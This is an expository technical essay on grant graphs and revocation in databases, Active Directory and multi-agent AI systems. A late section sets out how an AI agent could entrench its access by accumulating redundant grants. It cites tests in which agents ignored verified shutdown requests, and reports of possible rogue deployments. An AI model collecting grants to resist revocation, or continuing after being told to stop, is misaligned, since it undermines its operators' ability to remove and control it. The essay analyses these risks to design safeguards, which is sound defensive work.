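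A third complaint does concern a ban on loops, but loops of membership. A user wanted the role `dd_owner` to create a role, `dd_user`, and then make `dd_user` a member of `dd_owner`. In release 16, whoever creates a role automatically becomes a member of it, so `dd_owner` was already a member of `dd_user` and the second membership would have closed a loop. Robert Haas, who wrote the new role-grant system, called the prohibition "really annoying" in this case. In *Re: Backward compat issue with v16 around ROLEs*, Luzanov offered a workaround that adds a third role, `dd_admin`, as a member of `dd_owner`. A stored procedure that runs with a superuser's authority then creates `dd_user` as a member of `dd_admin`. Because the superuser is technically the creator, `dd_owner` never becomes a member of `dd_user`, and no loop forms. Luzanov admitted that this was "not very nice" and suggested that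 redesigning the roles might be better.

### What a complete ban would cost

PostgreSQL could close the mutual-grant loophole with a stricter check. On a graph without circles, the current check accepts a grant from C to B if C has a grant path from O that avoids B. A complete ban would accept it only if no chain of grants with the option leads from B to C:

| C's sources of the option | Current check on C → B | Complete ban on C → B |
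|---|---|---|
| O | accepts | accepts |
| O and B | accepts | rejects |
| B | rejects | rejects |

The complete ban is sufficient, at least for grants in the access list. If a graph has no circles, deleting grants can't create one, so the counting rule stays accurate through any series of revocations. The ban still requires a search from B along the grants that carry the option, but the search happens when a privilege is granted instead of when it is revoked. This helps because revocations are often more urgent than grants, and because the error message goes to the person about to close the circle, who can choose another way to share the privilege.

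Nobody loses access immediately when the system rejects a grant under this ban. For a chain to lead from B to C, B must already have the privilege and the grant option, so C's grant would only have given B a second source. But B might need that source later. Suppose B and C manage two departments, both have the grant option from O, and B has already granted the privilege to C. The ban stops C from granting it to B. If O later revokes its grant to B in a reorganization, B loses access, although under the reachability rule B would have kept it through C. C can then grant the privilege to B, because the revocation has also removed B's grant to C. The ban therefore causes an interruption and requires one more command, much as the timestamp rule does.

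Who gets the second source depends on who acts first. If B grants first, C has two sources and B has one, and if C grants first, it's the other way round. In a group of $n$ people who all have the option from O, there are $n(n-1)$ possible grants within the group, but a graph without circles can contain at most

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

of them. At least one person will always have no backup from within the group, because if everyone had a grantor in the group, following the grants backwards would eventually lead round a circle.

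Such a ban would also cause trouble for people who aren't trying to create circles. Suppose C again grants a privilege, with the option, to a team list that includes C's own grantor, B. In PostgreSQL the error cancels the whole command, so nobody on the list receives the privilege. C then has to find the name that caused the error, and the message refers only to "your own grantor", even if the circle passes through several other people.

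For PostgreSQL, existing databases are probably the largest obstacle. Tiwari's objection is stronger against a complete ban, because every database that already contains mutual grants would produce errors when restored. Replacing the counting rule with a search at revocation would avoid this. The next revocation on a table would remove any orphaned cycle from its access list, and PostgreSQL could drop the check at grant time. Backups would then restore as long as they listed the grants in order outward from the owner. People could still grant privileges to each other as a fallback, and those grants would lose their effect once no chain of grants connected them to the owner.

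## How many revocations it takes to remove a holder

Under the reachability rule, a holder keeps the privilege as long as a grant path from the owner remains. The *cut number* $c(X)$ of a holder X is the smallest number of grants whose removal leaves X without a grant path. This is also the fewest revocations that can remove X, because each command removes one grant and the system then removes whatever depended on it.

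The cut number is at most the number of grants to X, since deleting all of them removes X. It is also at most the number of grants O has made, and it can be far lower than either.

### Paths that share no grant

Suppose X has $k$ grant paths and no grant belongs to more than one of them. A single revocation breaks at most one of these paths, so removing X takes at least $k$ revocations. Menger's theorem, a result in graph theory from 1927, implies that this bound is exact:

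$$c(X) = \text{the largest number of grant paths from } O \text{ to } X \text{ that share no grant.}$$

A system can find these paths as follows:

1. Ignore grants without the grant option unless they are grants to X, because they can't lead any further.
2. Search outward from O for a path to X and mark its grants as used.
3. Search again. This time the search may follow unused grants forwards and used grants backwards, from grantee to grantor. A backward step reroutes a path found earlier.
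4. If the search reaches X, mark the grants it followed forwards as used and those it followed backwards as unused. There is now one more path. Repeat step 3 until a search fails to reach X.

The last search also shows which grants to revoke. Let $U$ be everyone it reached. Every grant from someone in $U$ to someone outside is in use, because the search would otherwise have followed it. No grant from someone outside $U$ to someone in $U$ is in use, because the search would have followed it backwards. Each path therefore leaves $U$ exactly once, so the number of grants leaving $U$ equals the number of paths, and revoking those grants cuts X off.

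This is a maximum-flow calculation in which each grant can carry one unit of flow. It takes $c(X) + 1$ searches, each of which visits any grant at most twice.

The cut number is the fewest revocations needed to remove a holder if every grantor is willing to revoke. Suppose O grants a privilege to five managers, all five grant it to B, and B grants it to X. The cut number of X is 1, because revoking B's grant to X is enough, but only B can revoke that grant. If B refuses, O has to revoke all five of its grants to the managers to remove X.

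### Who can remove a holder alone

A principal P *dominates* X if every path from O to X goes through P. *Planar Reachability Under Single Vertex or Edge Failures* (2021) gives this definition for directed graphs in general. O and X trivially dominate X. If any other dominator loses the privilege, X loses it too.

Someone who dominates X can end X's access without anyone's help by revoking each of their own grants that leads to X. Anyone else acting alone would leave X with a path that avoids them, because they can revoke only grants they made.

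If the cut number is 1, all paths to X share a grant, so whoever made that grant dominates X. But a grantor can dominate X even when the cut number is greater than 1. In the example with five managers, O dominates X but needs five revocations to remove X without anyone else's help.

The dominators of all holders form a tree rooted at O, where each holder's parent is their nearest dominator. The people above X in this tree are exactly those who can remove X on their own, and the people below X are those who lose access whenever X does. An administrator could look up both before revoking anything. Lengauer and Tarjan published a practical algorithm that computes the tree in almost linear time, and *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* recounts how later researchers reached linear time, after finding errors in some of the early attempts.

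### Twelve grants to one holder

Take a graph in which every grant carries the grant option:

- O → A, O → B, A → X, B → X

The paths through A and B share no grant, so the cut number is 2. Only O can remove X without another grantor's help. Each path has two grants, and revoking one from each path removes X, so there are four ways to remove X with two revocations.

Now A grants the privilege to ten more people, $I_1$ to $I_{10}$, and each of them grants it to X. X then has twelve grantors and twelve grant paths, but eleven of those paths begin with O → A. O can still remove X by revoking its grants to A and B, so the cut number is still 2.

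With the ten intermediaries, A needs eleven revocations instead of one to withdraw everything X has received through A, one for A's own grant to X and one for each intermediary. If a single intermediary revokes X's privilege, X still holds it through eleven other grants.

Redundancy below a grantor therefore obstructs that grantor and everyone further downstream, but not the people upstream. The next table shows the effect of adding other grants to the twelve-grant graph. It counts only paths that don't visit anyone twice.

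| Graph | Grants to X | Grant paths | Cut number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten intermediaries below A | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| The same, and B also grants to all ten | 12 | 22 | 2 |
| Ten intermediaries, and X and D grant to each other | 13 | 12 | 2 |
| Ten intermediaries, and O also grants to $I_1$ | 12 | 13 | 3 |

B's ten extra grants nearly double the number of paths but leave the cut number unchanged, because every new path begins with O → B. One extra grant from O to an intermediary raises the cut number to 3.

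The circle between X and D gives X a thirteenth grant but no new path. D has the privilege only from X, so any chain that reaches X through D has already passed through X. Under the counting rule, by contrast, O's two revocations would leave X and D as an orphaned cycle.

Circles elsewhere in the graph can include useful grants. If B and C both have a privilege from O and grant it to each other, each gains a second source. But a set of separate paths to any one holder never needs every grant in a circle. In this example, each holder's second path uses the grant it receives, not the one it makes.

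### Who else loses access

Two revocations are enough to remove X from the twelve-grant graph, but they also take the privilege away from other people. The *collateral loss* of a cut is the number of other holders who lose access. These are five ways to remove X, without the circle:

| What people revoke | Revocations | Who must act | Others who lose the privilege | People besides O who can grant it to X again |
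|---|---|---|---|---|
| O → A and O → B | 2 | O | 12 | 0 |
| O → A and B → X | 2 | O and B | 11 | 1 |
| Only the grant options of A and B | 2 | O | 10 | 0 |
| A → X, B → X and the grant options of the ten | 12 | A and B | 0 | 2 |
| Every grant to X | 12 | A, B and the ten | 0 | 12 |

Revoking only the grant options is better for O than revoking the grants, because A and B can still use the privilege. The ten intermediaries lose it either way, because A no longer has the grant option that its grants to them depend on.

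When several cuts have the smallest possible size, one of them always keeps everyone whom any of the others would keep. To see why, let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be the sets of people who still have a grant path after two such cuts, and let $d(U)$ be the number of grants that lead out of a set $U$. For any two sets in a directed graph,

$$d(U_1) + d(U_2) \ \ge\ d(U_1 \cap U_2) + d(U_1 \cup U_2).$$

The left side is $2c(X)$. Both sets on the right include O and exclude X, so revoking the grants that lead out of either set cuts X off, and each term is at least $c(X)$. Both terms must therefore equal $c(X)$, so revoking the grants that lead out of $U_1 \cup U_2$ is also a smallest cut. It leaves everyone in either set with access, because the paths that reach them stay inside the combined set. In the twelve-grant graph, this cut is O → A and B → X, which leaves B with access. A system can find the smallest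 cut that leaves the most holders with access by running the last search of the path-finding procedure backwards from X.

A larger cut can do less harm, as the table shows, but some loss may be unavoidable. If D's only source of the privilege is a grant from X, D loses access whichever grants people revoke to remove X. The same is true of everyone else whom X dominates.

If O wants to remove X but insists that one particular person keep access, this can greatly increase the number of revocations. In the twelve-grant graph, keeping $I_1$ requires preserving O → A → $I_1$. People then have to revoke A → X, $I_1$ → X, one grant on each of the nine other paths through A, and one on the path through B, for a total of twelve revocations instead of two.

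On a large graph, even working out the cheapest way to do this is hard. Duan (2026), in *Directed Reachability-Preserving Minimum Edge Cut*, studied the problem for graphs in which each arrow has its own removal cost. If the path to the protected person is fixed, the problem is easy, because the system only has to find the cheapest way to separate everyone on that path from X. Writing $f(P)$ for the cost of doing so for a path $P$ to the protected person Y, the answer is

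$$\min_{P:\, O \to Y} f(P).$$

There can be exponentially many paths to choose from. Duan proved that the problem is NP-hard, even on graphs that have no cycles and can be drawn without crossing arrows. Duan also gave a fast method that uses at most a constant times $\sqrt{n}$ times the minimum number of revocations, where $n$ is the number of principals.

These results apply when people can only delete grants. If O can also make new ones, O can first grant the privilege directly to the ten intermediaries, without the grant option, and then revoke the grant options of A and B. Only X loses access, and only O can restore it. However, O must then do all the granting that A and B used to do.

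### Why a removed holder can return

Deleting every grant to X takes twelve revocations and leaves everyone else's access unchanged. A, B and the ten intermediaries therefore keep the privilege and the grant option. Any one of them can give X access again with a single command, so the removal lasts only while all twelve refrain.

Delays can also be a problem. If twelve people have to act and some take a few days, those who revoked early could renew their grants before the last person acts, perhaps because X complains that something has stopped working. Running all the revocations in one transaction avoids this, but only an administrator who can act for every grantor can do that.

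Even finding the grantors can be tedious. On a mailing list for the Firebird database, an administrator complained about having to look up who had granted a role before removing it. Vinkenoog (2013), in *RDB$ADMIN and Role Revocation*, replied that this followed the SQL standard and that the only shortcut was to delete rows directly from the system's privileges table, which he called a hack. He suggested adding a cascading form of REVOKE, but a cascade follows only the grants that depend on the revoked one, so it wouldn't find X's other grantors.

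According to *Statements for Revoking Privileges* in Firebird's current manual, an administrator with full privileges can run REVOKE ALL ON ALL to remove every privilege a user has been granted, regardless of who granted it. If anyone else runs the command, it removes only the grants that person made. The command covers every object in the database, though the user keeps any access granted to PUBLIC. The manual recommends it for blocking a user's access quickly, but does not mention any restriction on granting privileges again later.

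A removal lasts only if either nobody willing to grant X the privilege has the grant option, or the system records a denial that overrides later grants. Cramer and Casini point out that people can issue such a denial even against someone who has never held the privilege. They add that a weak revocation can't be resilient, because a resilient revocation has to block other people's grants.

If X later needs access for a good reason, someone must remember to withdraw the denial. That drawback seems acceptable if X misused the data, but not after a routine change of duties.

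### Good reasons for a second grantor

A holder with cut number $k$ keeps access after any $k - 1$ revocations. This makes the holder harder to remove, but it is useful when a revocation is a mistake or has nothing to do with the holder. For example, if a nightly payroll program's only grant comes from A, the payroll stops when A moves to another department and loses the privilege. A second grant from B keeps it running.

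For this purpose, the dominators matter more than the number of grants. Without B's grant, X would still have eleven grants in the larger graph, but A would dominate X. If O then revoked A's privilege, the payroll would stop despite the ten intermediaries below A.

Organizations also keep privileges they rarely use. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) gives the example of an account with administrative rights on many machines, which may need to keep them all in case of unforeseen problems. *Adaptive Wizard for Removing Cross-Tier Misconfigurations in Active Directory* (Ngo, Guo and Nguyen) warns that removing some permissions that look redundant could cause serious disruption. The graph alone doesn't show which permissions are needed, so someone who knows the work has to check.

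### Cutting identity graphs in practice

Most of the evidence on cutting large permission graphs comes from network security rather than databases. Defenders draw a graph of an organization's accounts, computers and groups, with an arrow wherever control of one gives control of another. An attacker who has taken over one computer can follow the arrows to others. Some arrows represent a user's login to a machine rather than a grant, but the calculation is the same because the attacker can reach a target only while a path to it remains.

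Dunagan and colleagues at Microsoft analysed such a graph for one large organization, using eight and a half days of data from March 2007. The graph had 351,919 nodes and 4,516,176 arrows. They sampled 1,000 machines as starting points, and from 981 of them an attacker could have taken over more than 1,000 others.

The Heat-ray system looked for small sets of arrows whose removal would separate large parts of the graph. It proposed 900 changes at a time, some of which covered many arrows at once, such as all the administrative rights of one group. A reviewer marked the changes that wouldn't stop people from doing their jobs. Before the next round, a machine-learning model used these answers to estimate how disruptive other changes would be.

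The number of dangerous starting points fell from 981 to 453 after one round and to 41 after ten. The reviewer accepted 1,745 of the 9,000 proposals, so most were unsuitable even though the system was learning what to avoid. The whole process took less than three hours. These results come from a calculation on the graph, with the changes judged by guidelines that the researchers had drawn up after talking to administrators. Making the 1,745 changes in practice would have taken much longer.

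Dunagan and colleagues also tested simpler methods that looked only at each node's incoming and outgoing arrows. One ranked groups by the number of members times the number of machines they administered. It found 167 groups whose administrative rights could be removed, slightly more than Heat-ray's 160, but 503 of the 1,000 starting points remained dangerous. Another restricted powerful accounts to logging in to one machine each and left 776 dangerous. The two methods together left 240, almost six times as many as Heat-ray, so counting a node's own connections can be as misleading as counting the twelve grants to X.

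More recent research focuses on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks. The usual aim is to cut every path from ordinary accounts to those that control the whole network. Removing a permission takes staff time, because someone must first check that it isn't needed. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) uses the example of an administrator who needs an hour for each permission and can remove eight in a working day.

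Ngo and colleagues studied how many such decisions it takes in practice to complete a cut. Their program shows an administrator one path at a time, and the administrator must remove one arrow from it. This continues until no path is left or the program reaches a limit on the number of proposals. The administrators were simulated. Each arrow $e$ had a score for how safe it seemed to remove, and the simulated administrator chose it from a path $p$ with probability

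$$\Pr(e \mid p) = \frac{\text{score}(e)}{\sum_{e' \in p} \text{score}(e')}.$$

In a test of the program on a real university's graph, with 125,444 nodes and 1,195,432 arrows, eight removals would have been enough to cut every path. With a limit of 30 proposals, the simulated administrators needed between 18.5 and 18.8 on average, depending on the method for choosing paths. At an hour each, that is more than two working days instead of one. On nine smaller artificial graphs, where three or four removals would have been enough, the averages were between 3.6 and 4.6.

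The gap arises because removing a grant that breaks the path on the screen may leave the other paths intact. In the twelve-grant graph, an administrator who always removed the last grant on the path would need twelve proposals to remove X, although two well-chosen ones would be enough.

Requiring a choice from every path also makes a complete cut more likely. An earlier method proposed arrows one at a time, and the administrator could decline any of them. On three of the artificial graphs, with a limit of ten proposals, the earlier method completed a cut in 96 to 144 of 512 trials, while the new program did so in 459 to 504. This comparison assumes that every path has an arrow the administrator can do without. If every permission on a path is essential, the administrator would have to remove an essential permission or leave the path open.

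The figure of eight removals also depends on how the researchers classified the university's accounts. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) explains that they didn't know which accounts the university treated as most sensitive. They put accounts that the data collection tool had flagged as administrative in the top tier, identified servers by their names, and put everything else in the lowest tier.

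Defenders have to repeat the search after completing a cut because new arrows keep appearing, much as A or B might grant X the privilege again. Ngo cites a 2025 report that about 70 percent of users in the networks it surveyed had at least one path to the most sensitive accounts, and attributes such paths to configuration errors and careless logins in day-to-day work.

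## How an AI agent could entrench its authority through grants

In those networks, people create most new paths by mistake. AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools) can also create paths, because they often hand parts of a task to other agents. If an agent has the grant option, each handover can add a grant to the graph. An agent could end up with so many grants that removing its access requires cooperation between people who don't know each other.

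### How agents come to have several grantors

A billing agent and a scheduling agent might both let a third agent read a customer database. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, describe this pattern and a similar one in which several coordinating agents share a specialist. They also extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 applications that developers built with LangGraph, a framework for combining agents. In 31 of the graphs, at least one step had more than one incoming arrow, and 29 graphs contained a cycle. The arrows show which steps can follow which, not who granted what, so they indicate only where shared or circular grants could arise.

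Circular grants can arise when a subagent delegates work back to the agent that assigned it. X might ask Y to check a report, and Y might return it with the access X needs to correct it. If the system records each handover as a grant, the graph contains X → Y and Y → X, even though neither agent was trying to keep its access.

Some redundant grants are deliberate, like the one from a second grantor that keeps a payroll program running, and others are left over from finished tasks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that dormant agents can keep their credentials and access to company systems. An agent could also collect grants so that it stays authorized after someone revokes one of them. The graph can look the same in all these cases, so to distinguish these cases an auditor would need to know who asked for each grant and for what task.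 The owner, O, can remove the agent without knowing this, because the same revocations work whatever the motive.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that an agent could entrench itself has four premises:

1. The agent can grant privileges, or get others to grant them to it.
2. Revoking one grant spares holders who have another source.
3. The agent has a reason to stay authorized.
4. Nobody audits the grant graph.

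If all of these hold, the agent can accumulate grants unnoticed until someone tries to remove it. No documented case seems to exist of an AI agent building circular grants to keep its access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry at OpenAI, found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated without permission, but this is not evidence that they manipulated grants.

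Whether an agent can grant anything depends on how people have set up the system. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for workflows in which agents delegate to each other, delegating is a separate operation, so a grant can leave it out. An agent that cannot grant anything may still be able to use another agent's authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks an agent that has it to act on its behalf, or launches a new agent to do so. Revoking all of an agent's grants would not stop other agents from acting on its requests.

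As with the circle between X and D in the previous section, X's own grants can make it harder to remove only if the system uses the counting rule. Suppose O's grant to X is the only one from outside, and X grants the privilege to a thousand subagents that each grant it back. Under the reachability rule, O could still remove the privilege from X and all the subagents with one revocation.

Agents with separate grants from O can protect one another, though. If O gives five agents the same privilege with the grant option, O can remove any one of them with one revocation. If each agent then grants the privilege to the other four, each has five paths that share no grant, so its cut number rises from 1 to 5. Removing the whole group still takes five revocations, because every path from O to an agent starts with one of O's five grants. Removing one agent therefore now takes as many revocations as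 removing all five. O can still let the other four keep the privilege by revoking only their grant options.

Revoking one grant leaves intact any authority X holds through other grants. An operator who wants to stop X altogether can instead disable X's identity, which ends all of X's authority regardless of who granted it. Liu and colleagues consider this appropriate when, for example, someone has stolen an agent's key. Only someone who controls the identity can disable it, and doing so interrupts everything X does for other people. The system must still remove any grants X made that no longer have support, or X's subagents could keep their access.

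**A reason to stay.** Researchers can test part of this premise by asking agents to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of 150 tasks and gave the agents a way to check that a request came from their operator. Across seven models and 63,000 tests, agents failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on software repair tasks, 1.4 percent on recorded sessions with developers, and 3.6 percent on command-line tasks. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

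In the developer sessions, 61 percent of the failures came from agents that continued after confirming that the request was genuine. The agents often said that the task came first or was nearly finished. Others doubted the request, and about half of the failures on the repair tasks came with no explanation. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that stated reasons don't establish what caused the behaviour. But an agent that didn't value its own survival could still seek a second source of access in order to finish its task.

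These tests didn't let agents collect grants. Also, a request to stop depends on the agent's cooperation, whereas a system can enforce a revocation without it. The results are therefore only weak evidence about what an agent might do before a revocation.

Broader evidence is also limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has significant limitations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small *rogue deployments* (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission),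 but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially in the following months.

**Audits.** The premise that nobody audits the graph is the one best supported by evidence from real systems. The surveys of company networks in the previous section found many unnoticed paths between ordinary and sensitive accounts. Agents may make audits harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains how a chain of delegations can lose its link to the person who authorized the work. One agent gives another a partial description of the task, and the second agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. An auditor who sees only that credential can't reconstruct the grant path.

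### Revoking one delegation between agents

VERA, the system that Liu and colleagues propose, applies the reachability rule to workflows that may span several organizations. It allows more than one *root*, a starting point of authority like O. If $G$ is the grant graph and $\text{reach}(G)$ is the set of agents that have a path from some root, then revoking a grant $e$ removes exactly the agents in

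$$\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}).$$

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as keeping access as long as an "independent" path remains. The path only has to avoid the revoked grant, so it may still go through the revoker.

To compare this rule with others, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflows and inputs in LangGraph, 20 times each, and recorded 2,000 delegations. In 13 of the combinations, some agent had more than one grantor. They calculated what would happen after each of 1,960 revocations. Removing the grantee and every agent downstream gave the right result in 35.7 percent of cases. It also removed the shared agent in all 320 cases they selected in which that agent had another grantor. A cascade that stopped at the boundary of one organization was right in 49 percent of cases, and missed at least one agent in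 all 880 cases in which an agent outside the organization should have lost access.

Liu and colleagues defined the right result by VERA's own rule, so VERA was right every time. The other methods' failure rates are more informative, although they come from workflows the researchers designed. The 20 repetitions were deterministic, so they add little to the 25 combinations.

A system can also wrongly preserve access when several grants are revoked together. Suppose A and B both revoke their grants to X. If the system works out the effect of each revocation separately and then combines the results, X keeps access, because each calculation assumes the other grant is still in place. On randomly generated graphs, this shortcut left someone with access they should have lost in about 21 percent of the sampled sets of two to four revocations. Such an error matters most during an incident, when an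 administrator is likely to revoke several grants at once.

VERA records repeated handovers between two agents as a series of separate events, so its graph has no cycles. VERA shows that a group of agents has lost its authority by checking a signed record of all the grants each member has accepted. Every remaining grant to a member must come from another member. This test would also identify an orphaned cycle.

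The organization that runs an agent signs the agent's record, so VERA can't detect missing grants if that organization signs false information. VERA also doesn't solve delayed revocation messages. On graphs of 2,000 agents, finding who loses access took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed proof took about 464 milliseconds.

### When work is already under way

Removing an agent from the graph doesn't undo what it has already started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that a revocation during a long task must interrupt the agents involved, because checking their permissions only at the start would miss it. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (September 2026), Zhu and Wang show why even interrupting the agents may not be enough.

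In their example, two roots, here called O and P, authorize the same agent. Under O's authority, the agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. O then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the local process end. But the message is still in the queue, and another program could act on it and complete the reservation. Removing the agent entirely would be too drastic because it may also be working for P.

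**Supporting roots.** Zhu and Wang's protocol records which roots could justify each piece of work. For a piece of work $x$, let $\Sigma(x)$ be the collection of minimal sets of roots that are sufficient to authorize it. A set is minimal if removing any root from it would make it insufficient. If either root is enough, then

$$\Sigma(x) = \{\{O\}, \{P\}\},$$

and the work could continue after O withdraws. If it needs both, then $\Sigma(x) = \{\{O, P\}\}$ and it has to stop.

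Several paths from the same root don't count as separate support. In the twelve-grant graph from the previous section, X has only one supporting set, $\{O\}$, however many intermediaries A adds. Ending all of O's current authority would remove X at once, along with A, B and the ten intermediaries. This is useful if O wants to stop a whole task, but much too broad if O objects only to X.

The protocol also records which set of roots each piece of work is using. If work is using O's authority and that authority is revoked, the work can't continue under P merely because P could have authorized it. The system must *rebind* the work to a supporting set that is still valid and excludes O's revoked authority. It rechecks the authorization and makes the change in one indivisible step, without changing or widening the remaining work. It also issues a single-use receipt. Without rebinding, work that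 O had authorized could continue in P's name with no new decision. A subagent's work needs its own rebinding unless the same step covers it.

*Agent-ZTA* (2026) takes a similar approach to individual requests. Each must identify the delegation path that supports it, and the system doesn't silently combine permissions from unrelated paths. If something goes wrong, the named path shows whose authority X was using.

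**New grants during a revocation.** An agent could make a grant while the system is working out whom to remove. If the search has already passed that part of the graph, it could miss the new recipient. Zhu and Wang avoid this by recording all grants and revocations under a root in one order. Revoking O's authority ends its current *epoch*, a numbered period of validity, and the system then refuses to create or widen any grant that relies on that epoch. Each new grant therefore comes either before the revocation, which then covers it, or after it, and fails.

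This freeze doesn't stop work that agents have already started. Each service that can carry out their actions must also install a *fence*, after which it rejects requests made under the old epoch. If a service accepts such a request after O's revocation but before the fence, the action stands, but the service must issue a receipt for it once the fence is in place.

The system also has to track messages between services, because two services could both correctly report that they had no work left while a message was travelling from one to the other. Each message therefore has a unique identifier, and the system must record whether the recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.

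The final check has three possible results. "Quiescent" means the old authority can't cause any new action through the registered services. "Not quiescent" means something is known to be unfinished. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing, and waiting alone can't change this result to "quiescent".

Zhu and Wang prove that the system never declares a root quiescent by mistake if nine assumptions hold, including that every relevant action goes through a registered service and that the records of supporting roots are complete. They also prove that some uncertainty is unavoidable. If a service can neither list its outstanding work nor block it, an outside observer may be unable to tell whether it has a delayed action.

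**The tests.** Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases on a local program. Seven of them examined an action that an agent had scheduled before its controller tried to cancel it:

| What the controller did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | accepted |
| Cancelled it and ended the root's epoch | 1 | accepted |
| Did both and installed a fence | 2 | rejected |
| Did all three, then restarted the system | 1 | rejected |
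| Did all three while another process had outdated records | 1 | rejected |

So ending the epoch was not enough without a fence. In the other ten cases, the system allowed work to move to a second valid root, refused work that needed two roots but presented only one, and returned "indeterminate" in both cases with missing evidence. All 17 outcomes matched those Zhu and Wang had specified. A separate checking program agreed with all 17 and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered and then made to look internally consistent.

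These results show only that the program follows the protocol in the chosen cases. The test used inert records in place of real actions and contacted no outside provider, so real services may not follow it. A service that never responds could also prevent the system from confirming that the revocation is complete.

### Safeguards and their costs

Most proposed safeguards address either circular grants or the number of separate grantors. The table shows what each would do by itself in a system that still uses the counting rule:

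| Safeguard | Prevents lasting circles? | Limits separate grantors? |
|---|---|---|
| No grant option by default | yes, among agents without it | no |
| One parent for each grant | yes | no |
| One grantor for each holder | yes | yes |
| Expiry no later than the parent's | yes, after a delay | no |
| A limit on the cut number | no | partly |
| A freeze during revocation | no | no |
| Roots issued only by people | no | no |

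Withholding the grant option is the simplest safeguard. An agent that summarizes contracts rarely needs to give other agents access to them. But an agent that does need help must ask whoever has the option, which could delay the task. As a compromise, DelegateGuard gives each grant a maximum delegation depth that must be lower than its parent's. An agent at depth zero can't delegate. Because the depth falls at every step, a chain of parent grants can never return to where it started, much as timestamps prevent circles in System R.

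In the ledger that Choi and colleagues use, each grant must name one parent, which rules out circular support but still lets a holder receive several grants. A stricter reading of that rule allows each holder only one grantor. This makes X easy to remove, but it also rules out backups like the payroll program's second grantor.

Between these extremes, a system could let each holder have at most $\Delta$ grantors. This also limits the cut number to $\Delta$. Choi and colleagues prove that, for $N$ holders, an exact record of one privilege then needs on the order of

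$$N\Delta \log_2 \frac{eN}{\Delta}$$

bits, so allowing more backups requires more storage. A disadvantage is that several grants that all depend on A could use up X's allowance, leaving no room for a useful backup from B.

Limiting the cut number directly would avoid that problem, since grants that depend on the same earlier grant don't raise it. But a new grant can raise the cut number of many people downstream, so the system would have to check all of them before accepting the grant. A low cut number also doesn't guarantee that the right person can remove the agent. If an agent could do serious damage, it may be better to require that a particular person dominate it, so that this person can remove it alone.

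**Expiry.** *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, and *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) both prevent a delegated grant from outlasting its parent:

$$t_{\text{end}}(\text{child}) \le t_{\text{end}}(\text{parent}).$$

This would eventually end an orphaned cycle even under the counting rule. Suppose the last grant from outside the group is gone, and let $T$ be the latest expiry date of any grant its members still have. Any new grant they make, and any grant that depends on it, must expire by $T$. The group therefore cannot extend its access beyond $T$ by renewing its grants.

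Making the original grants short-lived reduces the delay, but someone then has to renew them, and a missed renewal could interrupt a long task. If O's system renews grants automatically, forgotten agents will keep their access until someone turns the renewals off. Expiry also can't stop an action that a service has already accepted. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short-lived grants and online checks for high-risk privileges, and records the longest acceptable delay before a revocation takes effect.

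**Freezes.** A freeze on new grants prevents a revocation from missing grants made during the revocation. It also blocks legitimate delegations under the same root, and in Zhu and Wang's protocol someone must separately authorize a new grant before O's authority can be used again. The freeze doesn't affect other roots, so P could still give X new access. To prevent that, every organization that can grant X the privilege would have to take part in the freeze.

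**Human approval.** In *Bounded Agents* (2026), every chain of authority starts with a person. Limits on delegation depth, irreversible actions and the like apply from the start of a session, and agents can't relax them. If only people can issue roots, an agent's cut number can't exceed the number of grants that people have made directly from those roots, whatever grants agents make to one another. But an agent could ask several people for the same access, and each might approve without knowing about the others. Showing them the agent's existing grants would help, but would make each review longer.

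Another option is to require approval from several people. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes delegations that are valid only if, for example, $n$ out of $m$ people approve. If all $m$ have approved, the agent loses its authority once fewer than $n$ approvals remain, which takes

$$m - n + 1$$

withdrawals. With three approvers, an agent that needs only one approval can survive two withdrawals. If it needs two approvals, two withdrawals remove it, and if it needs all three, any one person can. Requiring more approvals therefore makes access harder to obtain and easier to revoke, but it also means that one approver's mistake or absence can stop work that everyone else wants to continue.
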